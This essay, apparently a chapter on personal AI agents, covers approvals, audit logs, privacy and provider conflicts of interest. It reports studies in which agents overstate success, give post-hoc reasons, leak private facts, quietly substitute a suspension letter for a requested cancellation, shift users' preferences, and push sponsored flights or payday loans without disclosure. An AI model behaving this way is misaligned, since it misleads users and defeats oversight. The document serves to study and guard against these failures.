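When an agent asks for approval, it can show the effects of an action instead of only describing them. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs a coding agent's command in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reports what changed. In one case, the user had asked the agent to run a deployment tool. The command matched the request exactly and Claude Code's auto mode allowed it, but the tool also overwrote a source file. The report showed the lost code. After the system blocked the command, the agent finished the job safely by copying the files itself. The typical report was under 1 kilobyte, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full technical trace. The tests used an automated approver, so they did not measure whether a tired person would read even the short report.

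A useful preview of cancelling Ruth's gym membership would be "Your membership ends on 31 January. You will not get a refund. Rejoining costs $60." Those facts should come from the gym's own cancellation page where possible, because the agent may have misunderstood what it is about to do. Many of a personal agent's actions can't be tested in a sandbox first. For example, the agent can show Ruth the exact email it will send to the dentist, but it can't test how the dentist will reply.

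A delay makes some otherwise irreversible actions reversible for a short time. If the software holds each outgoing message for twenty minutes and offers a cancel button, Ruth can stop one she regrets. But she has to notice it first, and a delay doesn't help when the agent is buying a train ticket whose fare is about to rise.

A digest takes less of her attention, since she can read about ten small actions together in the evening. It suits actions she can still correct, such as calendar entries and returnable purchases. It needs to reach her before the return period ends. It also needs to list unusual items first, or she will soon skim it as people skim permission requests.

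These methods work best in combination. The agent can list calendar entries in the digest and send routine messages after a delay, but it needs to show Ruth a preview and get her approval before ending a contract. An automated checker can monitor all of these actions and alert Ruth to step in when the agent is struggling. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval if the checker blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

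### A record the user can use

Most software logs list technical events that only an engineer could read. Ruth needs entries she can check against her own knowledge and act on. The table shows an entry for a kettle and where each part should come from.

| Part of the entry | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action and result | Bought a kettle for $40 including delivery. The shop confirmed the order at 9:16. | Payment software and the shop |
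| Reason it started | Your message at 8:50: "The kettle has died." | The app |
| Permission | Household goods, up to $50 an order. $60 left this month. | Permission software |
| Options rejected | A $38 kettle (nine days to deliver) and a $52 one (over your limit). The search returned 31 others that the agent did not open. | Search log; the agent supplies the reasons |
| Personal facts | Opened: your address and past orders. Said to matter: you have used this shop before. | Access log; the agent says which mattered |
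| Information sent out | Your name, address and a card token, to the shop. | Network log |
| How to undo it | Free return until 2 April. | The shop's terms |

The entry should also disclose any commission. Ruth will rarely read all of this, but if she suspected the agent of favouring one shop, she would want to see the 31 unopened kettle listings. The software should store the entries where the agent cannot edit or delete them.

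The reasons an agent gives for its choices need a separate label because they may be wrong. When Ruth asks why it chose this kettle, the model generates a plausible answer from the conversation and the product details, without looking up the computation that produced the choice. It may cite the good reviews even if it picked the kettle because it was first on the page. Reasoning that the model wrote before choosing can also omit things that influenced the choice.

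Agents also misreport results. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of the recorded coding sessions. The shop's confirmation therefore belongs in the first row of the table.

A tester can check an agent's stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the agent says it chose a kettle for its delivery date, the tester gives both kettles the same date and repeats the choice several times, because a model's choices vary. If the agent still nearly always picks the same kettle, the date probably didn't decide the choice. Ruth won't do this at home, but a provider or an auditor could do it for a sample of purchases.

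Regulators have their own reasons to want records. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2026 that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson spoke at a Reuters event on 25 September and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Ferguson also criticised language that makes agents sound like people, which he regards as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He did not want new laws yet.

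Zweifel-Keegan concludes that the remarks create a de facto federal standard. The column predicts that companies will need logs that nobody can alter, recording who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced. Companies without such logs may struggle to defend themselves under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. This is one columnist's view, and the FTC has issued no such rule. Ferguson also compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. This is clear enough when a company directs its own agent, but Ruth instructs her personal agent herself, so a provider could use the comparison to blame her. A log that only the provider can read would not help her answer, so she should be able to download her own copy, including the permission in force at the time.

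### Extending autonomy on the agent's record

After some months Ruth will want to stop approving things the agent always gets right. If the software works out which ones from her approvals, the agent could gain freedom just by tiring her out. The coding system in *Hedwig* (2026) uses approvals in a similar way. When a simulated user had approved 19 of 20 actions, it inferred that the user wanted fewer check-ins and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. It still asked in strict mode or when there were warning signs such as security-sensitive files. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, so almost anyone would qualify for fewer check-ins, including someone who has stopped reading the requests.

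A safer rule counts checked results:

1. Keep a separate count for each kind of action. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a proposed design for personal agents, similarly treats autonomy in reading, messaging, spending and other activities as separate quantities.
2. Decide in advance what error rate would be tolerable, given what one error costs and how often the agent will act.
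3. Count an action as error-free only if somebody has checked the result. Pressing "approve" is not enough.
4. When the count is high enough, let the agent propose one small extension. Only the user can grant it, and it should have an end date.
5. Narrow the agent's autonomy immediately after a serious error or any breach of permission, even a harmless one. Do the same when the model or its tools change. The agent may also narrow its own autonomy when it is uncertain, as in the *Personal Singularity* design.
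6. Never extend autonomy this way for actions where a single mistake would be more than the user could bear.

Suppose Ruth's agent has drafted 60 replies telling the school whether her son will attend something. She compared each one with the family calendar and found no errors. If every reply has the same probability *p* of containing an error, and errors are independent, the chance of 60 correct replies in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest error rate that her record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

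(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

An agent that gets one reply in twenty wrong could therefore still have produced this perfect record. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free actions. To bring it down to 1%, Ruth would need 299 correct replies with no errors, and for 0.1% she would need about 3,000. If she had found one error among the 60, the limit would have been about 7.7%.

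The calculation assumes she noticed every error. If she notices only half, the limit doubles to about 10%. If she does no better than the testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, it rises to about 36%, and her 60 clean replies are very weak evidence. She could get better evidence by carefully checking ten replies against the calendar than by glancing at 60.

The sixty replies are also probably not independent tests, because they were similar and all went to the same school secretary. They reveal little about how the agent would handle a fraudulent email that appears to come from the school. Neither these replies nor the forty correct purchases are evidence about whether the agent favours its provider's partners.

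At a 5% error rate, another 60 replies would contain three mistakes on average. Ruth can accept three wrong answers about a parents' evening, but not one about her son's medication. Until the end of June, she therefore lets the agent send attendance replies to the school office's usual address after a twenty-minute delay. Everything else still needs her approval. The digest includes five of the attendance replies a month, chosen at random, for her to check properly.

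In May the agent accepts a $35 place on a museum trip for Ruth's son. Ruth would have said yes, but she had given it permission to confirm attendance, not to agree to a charge. The software goes back to holding every message, and the count starts again. The count would also start again if the provider replaced the model, since the old model wrote the 60 good replies. The provider could shorten the wait by running the new model on the same 60 school emails and showing Ruth only the replies that differ in substance.

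## Respecting the user's privacy and judgement

An agent can send 60 correct replies to the school and still tell the secretary more than she needs to know about Ruth's family. It can also pay every bill on time while overruling Ruth about how she spends the rest of her money. An error count would not include either problem. Many providers say their agents respect users, but the claim is useful only if it describes behaviour that a tester can look for.

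### What there is to respect

So far "autonomy" has meant how far an agent operates without its user. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call this functional autonomy, and point out that a robot vacuum cleaner has it. Personal autonomy is more demanding. A person who has it can work out what matters to her, weigh reasons and act on them, resist impulses, and change her aims when she finds better ones.

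*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides personal autonomy into two parts. *Authenticity* means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are her own, and not the product of manipulation or distortion. *Agency* means that she can act on them, which requires meaningful options. Ruth's agent would reduce her agency if it hid every job advert outside her town, and would threaten her authenticity if it gradually convinced her that she was not the sort of person who moves.

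Ruth's behaviour might look the same in both cases, so Prunkl argues that observing users is not enough. Prunkl adopts a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. Applying this test requires asking Ruth how she feels about her decision once she has reflected on it.

Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that software can literally respect anyone, because it is not a moral agent and has no duties. They say there are norms for how a system ought to be, and the people who design and use it have duties to make it that way. These duties are weighty but not absolute, and they matter more when the decision is important. A rule such as "the agent sends a hotel only what the hotel needs" therefore has to specify who must ensure that the agent follows it. For most of the rules below, that is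 the provider.

### Information and the setting it came from

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed *contextual integrity*, the theory that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where someone shared that information. Ruth's pharmacist can know what medicine she takes, for example, but would violate her privacy by telling Ruth's employer. People often think of privacy as secrecy, with some facts marked private and the rest free to share, but this doesn't fit ordinary cases like Ruth's, where it matters who receives the information.

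To judge whether a flow of information is appropriate, one has to know whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared (in confidence, for example, or only to fill a prescription). Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, observe that the same item may be fine to send to the family group and wrong to send to a colleague. A list of sensitive topics cannot capture that difference, and it can also block too much, such as the prescription a pharmacist needs. *Loose Lips* (2026) notes that models both disclose information inappropriately and leave out what a task requires.

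Suppose Ruth's shopping account contains several receipts for glucose test strips. The table shows how contextual integrity applies to these receipts and to two other things her agent can read.

| Information | Proposed use | Does it fit the setting? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts for test strips | Remind Ruth to reorder them | Yes, if she asked for help with household orders | Remind her privately |
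| The same receipts | Store "Ruth has diabetes" | No. She never said so, and the strips may be for her father | Keep the purchase, not the diagnosis |
| The same receipts | Ask a hotel for a fridge "for medical supplies" | No. The hotel doesn't need the reason | Ask whether the room has a fridge |
| A letter about a missed loan payment | Warn Ruth before she spends the money | Yes, if only she sees the warning | Tell her, and keep it off the family calendar |
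| Her sister's email about a pregnancy | Explain to a cousin why her sister is not travelling | No. Her sister told Ruth in confidence | Say only that the date does not suit |

The second row is the hardest to enforce, because agents also rely on inference to be helpful. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) illustrates what a model can work out from a person's phone. About 8.5% of the inferences concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health. One correct inference was that a participant had struggled with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and was taking Concerta for it.

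An agent may also infer a fact that no single record contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory, read in a third session, shows that the code means a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the agent may mention the counselling. In tests of 288 such cases, agents with six different memory systems stated the full secret 5.9% to 13.9% of the time, although the task did not need it and they had been instructed not to volunteer private facts. The main test used one small model, so the rates may not carry over to Ruth's agent. But a filter that checks each record as the agent stores it would not have flagged any of these records.

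An agent's memory needs its own limits. The provider can store each fact with its source, date and purpose, and keep what the user said separate from what the agent inferred. Inferences about health, religion, sex or debt should expire when the task ends unless the user confirms them. If the user deletes a receipt, the software should also delete anything the agent inferred from it. A tester can check this by adding a receipt, deleting it, and asking for a restaurant recommendation a week later to see whether the receipt still affects the answer.

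Ordinary preferences go out of date too. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would stop using a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, after it had ended. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 25.7% of cases when it worked from a running summary of the user, and in 51.4% when it retrieved separate stored facts, which can be relevant to the question but no longer true of the user.

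### How well agents keep things to themselves

An early remedy was to limit the data the agent could reveal. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), a separate model selects the data a task needs, and the agent that talks to outsiders sees only that data. An outsider who hijacks the conversation therefore cannot extract the rest. In tests on invented profiles, this design scored about 90% on both privacy and usefulness, while attacks cut an ordinary agent's privacy score by about 50%.

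The design assumes that someone knows the task before choosing the data, but Ruth's agent has to read her email to discover that there is a task. It can still use one component to read widely and another to write messages from the few facts that the first passes on.

Most agents have no such separation, and recent tests suggest that they share too much. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on 936 office and personal tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and WhatsApp. Each task could be done without the protected facts. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, leaked at least one protected fact in 32.5% of tasks, and the worst did so in 94.4%. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, so a provider cannot rely on a result for the model alone.

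These rates overstate the danger in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information. The differences between kinds of information are more informative. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit card details. They seem to recognise facts that would look sensitive anywhere, but miss those that are sensitive only because of who would see them.

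Goel and Gurevych found a similar pattern when they stress-tested 15 agents, 12 of which leaked information in more than half the scenarios. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The model sent all twelve items, including the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. More useful agents were not reliably more discreet. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information most often, in 96.6% of scenarios, but leaked in 98.3%.

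Some leaks are easy to reduce. When Goel and Gurevych made three models name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the runs in which the agent attempted the task. The agents also included the required information more often. A separate filter that removed sensitive material afterwards did much worse, because it had no information about the task and deleted things the recipient needed. *Trilemma* (2026), which tested seven open-weight models, found that adding a single sentence about confidentiality reduced the share of agents that disclosed personal information from 71% to 29% if the sentence was moderate, and to 1% if it was strict.

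Instructions of this kind do more to limit what an agent states outright than what others can infer from its replies. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to handle routine requests, such as booking a conference hotel, for users whose records pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. A second model, playing the recipient, saw only the request and the reply and tried to guess what was private about the user. The researchers took its rate of correct guesses and subtracted the rate when the records contained no such clues.

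Given a prompt about privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the private fact, but in 25.2% of cases at least one of five replies let the recipient guess it within three tries. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was about 16%. The clues were requests that nobody had asked the agent to make and that it didn't need to complete the booking, such as low-salt food, a room away from the lift, or a fridge for medicine. A test that searches messages for the word "diabetes" would have passed nearly every reply.

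An agent can also be indiscreet with the user herself. Ruth may not want her agent to bring up a miscarriage when she asks for a film to watch, or when someone else can see her screen. Jiang and colleagues tested eight systems on digital histories for 200 synthetic users, which they built from real social media activity and added events to, such as bereavement, divorce and job loss. When a user asked an unrelated question, the systems scored between 38.0% and 77.3% for leaving the event out. When the user had asked nothing and the agent should have stayed silent about the event, scores ran from 32.4% to 64.1%. A system that usually leaves such events out of its answers may still raise them unprompted. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scored 70.1% on the first test but 32.4%, the lowest score, on the second.

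A model can get a good privacy score by sharing nothing, so tests should also measure whether it shares what a task requires. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a developer's report on a model that runs on the user's own device, gives two measures from a benchmark called CIMemories. The *violation rate* covers facts revealed in the wrong context, and the *coverage rate* covers necessary facts that the model did share. Providers also need to repeat the tests, because Guo and colleagues found 4 to 19 percentage points more leaking tasks when they ran each task five times instead of once. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had leaked about 26% of protected facts after 48 tasks, though further training kept the figure below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained to be more helpful may start volunteering things from memory, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

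### When the user's wishes conflict

In January Ruth asks her agent to help her save $250 a month to repair the roof. At eleven one night in March she tells it to buy a $180 coat. She made both requests herself and the agent can't fully serve both, so her permission doesn't settle what it should do.

The agent could follow Ruth's latest instruction. This is easy to check and keeps her in charge. But she made the plan because she expected evenings like this one, and an agent that drops it as soon as she contradicts it has not given her the help she asked for. The policy also favours whoever reaches her at a weak moment, such as a shop that emails her a discount at half past ten.

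The agent might instead serve Ruth's reflective preference, meaning what she would want after thinking over the relevant facts. This is close to Christman's test, and it explains why her saving plan seems to deserve more weight than a late-night impulse. But the agent can't observe this preference and has to guess it. It could guess wrong if, for example, her old coat has ripped and she has an interview on Monday. If it refuses to buy the coat, it is being paternalistic, which for Prunkl means infringing a person's autonomy against her will with good intentions. Even if the agent guessed correctly, it would have made a decision that was hers to make.

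A third possibility is to enforce limits that Ruth set in advance. Suppose she said in January, "If I try to buy clothes for more than $100, make me wait until the next day." The agent no longer has to guess, because she wrote the rule. But it's unclear why a rule she set in January should bind her in March, when she knows more about her situation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard this and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would defeat the purpose of her earlier instruction.

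None of the three works alone. By default, the agent should follow Ruth's latest instruction. A guess about what she would want on reflection can justify a reminder, such as "This leaves $70 for the roof this month. Shall I buy it?", but never a refusal. An advance limit should override her later instructions only if she explicitly said it should and chose at the same time how to lift it.

A one-day delay is a mild limit of this kind, since Ruth can still buy the coat tomorrow. A person with bipolar disorder who has run up debts during manic episodes may sensibly choose a much stronger one, such as requiring a friend to approve any purchase over $1,000. The more a user could lose from a limit, the clearer the evidence should be that she wanted it. She should also review it from time to time when she is not trying to buy anything.

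### Why more use can mean less benefit

A provider can misjudge which of Ruth's wishes is genuine if it relies on watching what she does. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why this can happen even if the company cares only about its users' welfare. For example, a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps may refill it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad.

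Their model describes a person going through a stream of items, such as the deals an agent shows Ruth in the evening. Her forward-looking side, called system 2, gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants another with probability *q*. The time spent on an item would have been worth *W* elsewhere. Her impulsive side, system 1, responds to an item with probability *p*, and when it does, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

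System 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives:

average session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The table sets *v* at 1.5 and *W* at 1.

| Version of the stream | *q* | *p* | Average items viewed | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
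| More useful | 0.84 | 0.20 | 6.50 | 2.88 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.60 | 6.50 | 1.00 |
| Too tempting | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (would be 8) | 0 (would be −0.50) |

Ruth spends equally long on the more useful version and the more tempting one, but she gets almost three times as much from the useful one. A provider that measured only the length of her sessions could not tell them apart. If it kept making the stream more tempting, her sessions would keep getting longer until she realised that visiting was not worth it and stopped altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

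In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, a perspective they adopt without arguing that it is always correct. Somebody who spends a happy hour looking at coats she will never buy has not necessarily made a mistake. Still, the provider cannot infer benefit from use without knowing whether that use reflects system 1 or system 2. Other data can help with this; for example, an agent could ask Ruth the next morning whether she was glad she had bought the coat.

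### An agent that changes what its user wants

An agent may have influenced the user's answer before it asks the question. Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how they score the AI's actions. Those actions can change the person's state of mind, so whether the AI has done well depends on which version of the person does the scoring.

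Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores this at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises the total of the scores he gives in each round, it should convert him when there are three or more rounds, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same incentive.

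Scoring everything by Bob's original state of mind would protect him here. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have to keep him one, which is called reward lock-in. Each of the eight objectives compared either rewards influence that people might not want or makes the agent so cautious that in many settings it should do nothing. Shortening the period over which the agent maximises its score removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

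Suppose Ruth's provider trains its agent on how satisfied she is each month. Keeping her to the saving plan is hard work and annoys her, so the agent would score higher by soothing her worries about the roof. By December she might be content to have spent the money on coats. Christman's test would not detect the agent's influence, because the agent would have partly shaped the judgement Ruth uses when she reflects.

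Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which of a person's preferences count when that person changes. For a personal agent, it would help to keep a dated statement of Ruth's aims, in her own words, that she can revise and the agent can't. Each revision should record who first raised the idea, to show what changed her mind, though this doesn't settle whether her earlier or later aims were right. Nothing is wrong if Ruth dropped the roof fund after a builder told her that the roof was sound, but if the agent had suggested dropping it six times, somebody should look into why.

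### Changing direction

An agent can also let the picture of a user it has built up over time override that user's current instruction. Yang (2026) studied this problem in *When History Overrides Intent*. It is roughly the opposite of sycophancy, in which a model gives too much weight to what the user says now.

Yang first tested six models in 270 conversations. In each, the model and a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing whether it had been right to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the discussion, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. In 73 conversations, the model withheld the message, usually by asking the executive to explain or reconsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4 of its 45 messages, and GPT-5.5 wrote all 45. Of the 197 messages the models did write, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies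 or a softer tone. Without the earlier discussion, the five models that Yang could test wrote all 130 messages.

In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. In 36, the model wrote an email announcing a pause or delay instead.

Yang ran an experiment with 360 participants to find out whether people notice. Each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment, used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting it, and later decided to withdraw when the lead investor pulled out most of its money. They then asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant followed a script that differed between groups.

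| Assistant's response | Sent a letter | Sent a letter that cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's own reason | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% |

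In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent a letter that did not do what they had asked for. Eleven of them still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. As a group, they rated their assistant no more inclined to change their minds than the one that complied. A provider that counted completed tasks would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants.

The money was imaginary and participants could not edit the letter, which probably made the substitution easier to miss or accept. Some participants had also changed their minds, and 43.3% of participants with the compliant assistant ended up preferring to suspend the investment. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often real agents mislead people like this. It does show that requiring the user's final approval is weak protection when the agent has written the text she is approving.

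A user's earlier instructions can still apply if the user meant them to. Yang reports that a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Ruth's one-day wait for clothes has the same kind of authority, but the agent's impression that she is a saver does not.

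For a personal agent, this suggests four rules:

1. Follow the current instruction unless the user has explicitly asked to be held to an earlier one.
2. Mention a conflict with an earlier aim once, and only if the stakes justify it. In Yang's experiment, even a polite offer of advice was followed by a large drop in completed tasks.
3. Deliver what she asked for or say plainly that it is something else. Put any important difference outside the letter or order, and get her approval for it.
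4. Update the record when she changes direction, so that she doesn't have to argue the point again next week.

A tester can check them by building up several weeks of history, giving one instruction that reverses it, and comparing the result with that instruction word by word.

### People who are not the user

Ruth can waive her own privacy, but not her sister's. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat respect for autonomy as something everyone owes everyone else, which includes the people in Ruth's inbox who never agreed to deal with an agent.

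Privacy harms to third parties are easy to overlook because the people who would complain are not the agent's customers. In one task from Guo and colleagues, an agent working for a recruiter sent a job applicant's background check to the hiring manager, who did not need it. In a run by Goel and Gurevych, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three of the user's staff into an update for a colleague. Neither user had asked for the disclosure, and the people whose information was shared had no settings they could use to prevent it.

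The agent should therefore use what other people tell Ruth only for the purpose for which they told her. It can remember until Saturday that a dinner guest is allergic to nuts, but it should not build a profile of the guest or guess at the guest's health. It should not lie to other people on Ruth's behalf, and when it writes to a friend by itself, the friend should be able to tell that the agent wrote the message. Before it forwards anything, it should check whom the information is about and who will receive it.

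Ruth's son is a harder case, because she is responsible for him and has a good claim to know some things he would rather keep private. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that people who are not yet fully able to govern their own lives have a right to take part in governing them, and his part grows as he gets older. If the school writes that he missed a lesson, the agent should tell her. If she asks it to reconstruct his Friday evenings from card receipts and his friends' messages, she can give permission for the accounts but not on behalf of his friends, and he should at least know that she is looking.

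## Dealing with the provider's conflicts of interest

The provider is responsible for carrying out most of the rules described so far, but it has interests of its own. For example, Ruth's kettle cost $12 more than an equally good one because of a commission. If the prices were $36 and $48 and the commission was 10%, the provider earned $4.80. If the agent did the same once a month for a million users, each user would lose only $144 a year, but together they would lose $144 million and the provider would collect $57.6 million.

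A provider that sells kettles itself keeps the whole profit on a sale, not just a commission. A seller may also pay to advertise among the agent's suggestions, whether or not Ruth buys anything. A provider that depends on her continued use gains if the agent brings her new deals every evening, or agrees with her when it should object. Even when a purchase was a good one, the provider's other businesses can benefit from a record of what she bought elsewhere and at what price.

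Providers also have reputations to protect. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether language models openly discuss damaging controversies about their own makers, and found that some companies' models play them down. The bias was too subtle to detect in normal use and appeared only in statistical tests over many answers.

Amazon's Alexa for Shopping combines several of these interests, because Amazon runs a shop, sells advertising to other sellers, and now acts as the shopper's buying agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the operator of a shopping agent should not collect competitive intelligence from the purchases it makes for users. They compare an operator that does so to a lawyer who trades stocks on information from a client, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing.

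General assistants have begun to carry advertising as well. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), Google extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in May 2025, and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year. A labelled ad beside an answer is much like one in a newspaper, but a payment that changes the answer itself, or what the agent buys, is more worrying. Users might not notice a drop in quality, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a chatbot to include ads in its answers lowered its scores on certain standard tests by only about 2%.

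### What models do when asked to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. They based their tests on the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of cooperative conversation, such as giving relevant and sufficient information, and on American rules against deceptive advertising. The site's system prompt (a provider's standing instructions to the model, which users don't normally see) named a few airlines that paid the site a commission and suggested favouring them. A user then asked which of two flights with comparable schedules to take. The sponsored flight cost $1,200–1,500 and the other $500–700.

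Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have since superseded these, so the individual figures matter less than the differences between them. Those differences suggest that a provider has to test each model separately.

The models also responded to signs of how well off the user was, such as her occupation. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed privileged and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. Ruth's agent can read her bank letters, so it would not need to guess how well off she is from such signs.

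To separate the user's loss from the company's gain, Wu and colleagues ran further trials that specified the user's wealth *w* and the commission rate *r*. If the sponsored flight costs *c*ₛ and the other costs *c*ₙ, they model the probability of a sponsored recommendation as:

*P* = σ(α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor. The size of β measures how strongly the extra cost, as a share of the user's wealth, counts against the sponsored flight. For example, an extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. γ measures how strongly the commission counts in the flight's favour.

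Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed its rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. The model usually followed the prompt's suggestion unless the user would struggle to afford the flight, and was evidently not calculating how to earn the site more money. With a model like this, limiting commission rates would do little if the prompt still told it which options to favour.

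In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and only wanted to book. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight, and on average 65% of the replies that did so did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first test, left out the sponsorship in nearly all such replies. Checking only for false statements would have missed these omissions, because Wu and colleagues detected none about price, duration or stopovers.

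The most harmful recommendations were for payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The user described serious money trouble, and the prompt instructed the model to promote certain payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus promoted these lenders in at most 1% of replies. The other nine models in this test did so in more than 60%, although the condition in the instruction gave them a reason not to.

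A provider cannot always correct a model's bias towards sponsored options by telling it to put the customer first. Given that instruction, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials.

In all these tests, the researchers wrote the sponsorship instruction themselves, so the results indicate what a model might do if its provider asked it to favour sponsors. They are not evidence that Amazon or OpenAI does this. Wu and colleagues also used only prompts. A provider could instead train a preference for sponsors into the model, and changing the prompt might not remove it.

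### What the user can do about it

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) and two older OpenAI models. They then added a short instruction to the user's request for a flight. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Instruction added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
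|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The exact rates depend on which model classifies the replies. Three classifiers gave starting rates from 47% to 71% for the same replies from the open-weight models, but their results for the four added instructions differed by less than 5 points.

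The most effective instruction is to make a table and choose the cheapest acceptable flight. The price criterion worked almost as well without the table, so it may account for much of the effect. It suits flights that differ mainly in price, but Ruth would not want the cheapest acceptable hotel if she had asked for a good one. Both flights were also given in the conversation, whereas a personal agent finds the options itself, so its table could compare five kettles neutrally and omit the best one. Ruth could write the comparison into her permission, since she may be asleep when the agent shops, but she would still depend on its search.

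Maier and colleagues did not try these instructions on payday loans, which the open-weight models promoted in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. They argue that a comparison would not help someone in financial distress, who cannot shop around, and that safety training is the only remaining control. They may be right, but a table comparing the full cost of the loan with the cost of asking the gas company for more time might help some people. More simply, a provider could refuse payday lenders as sponsors.

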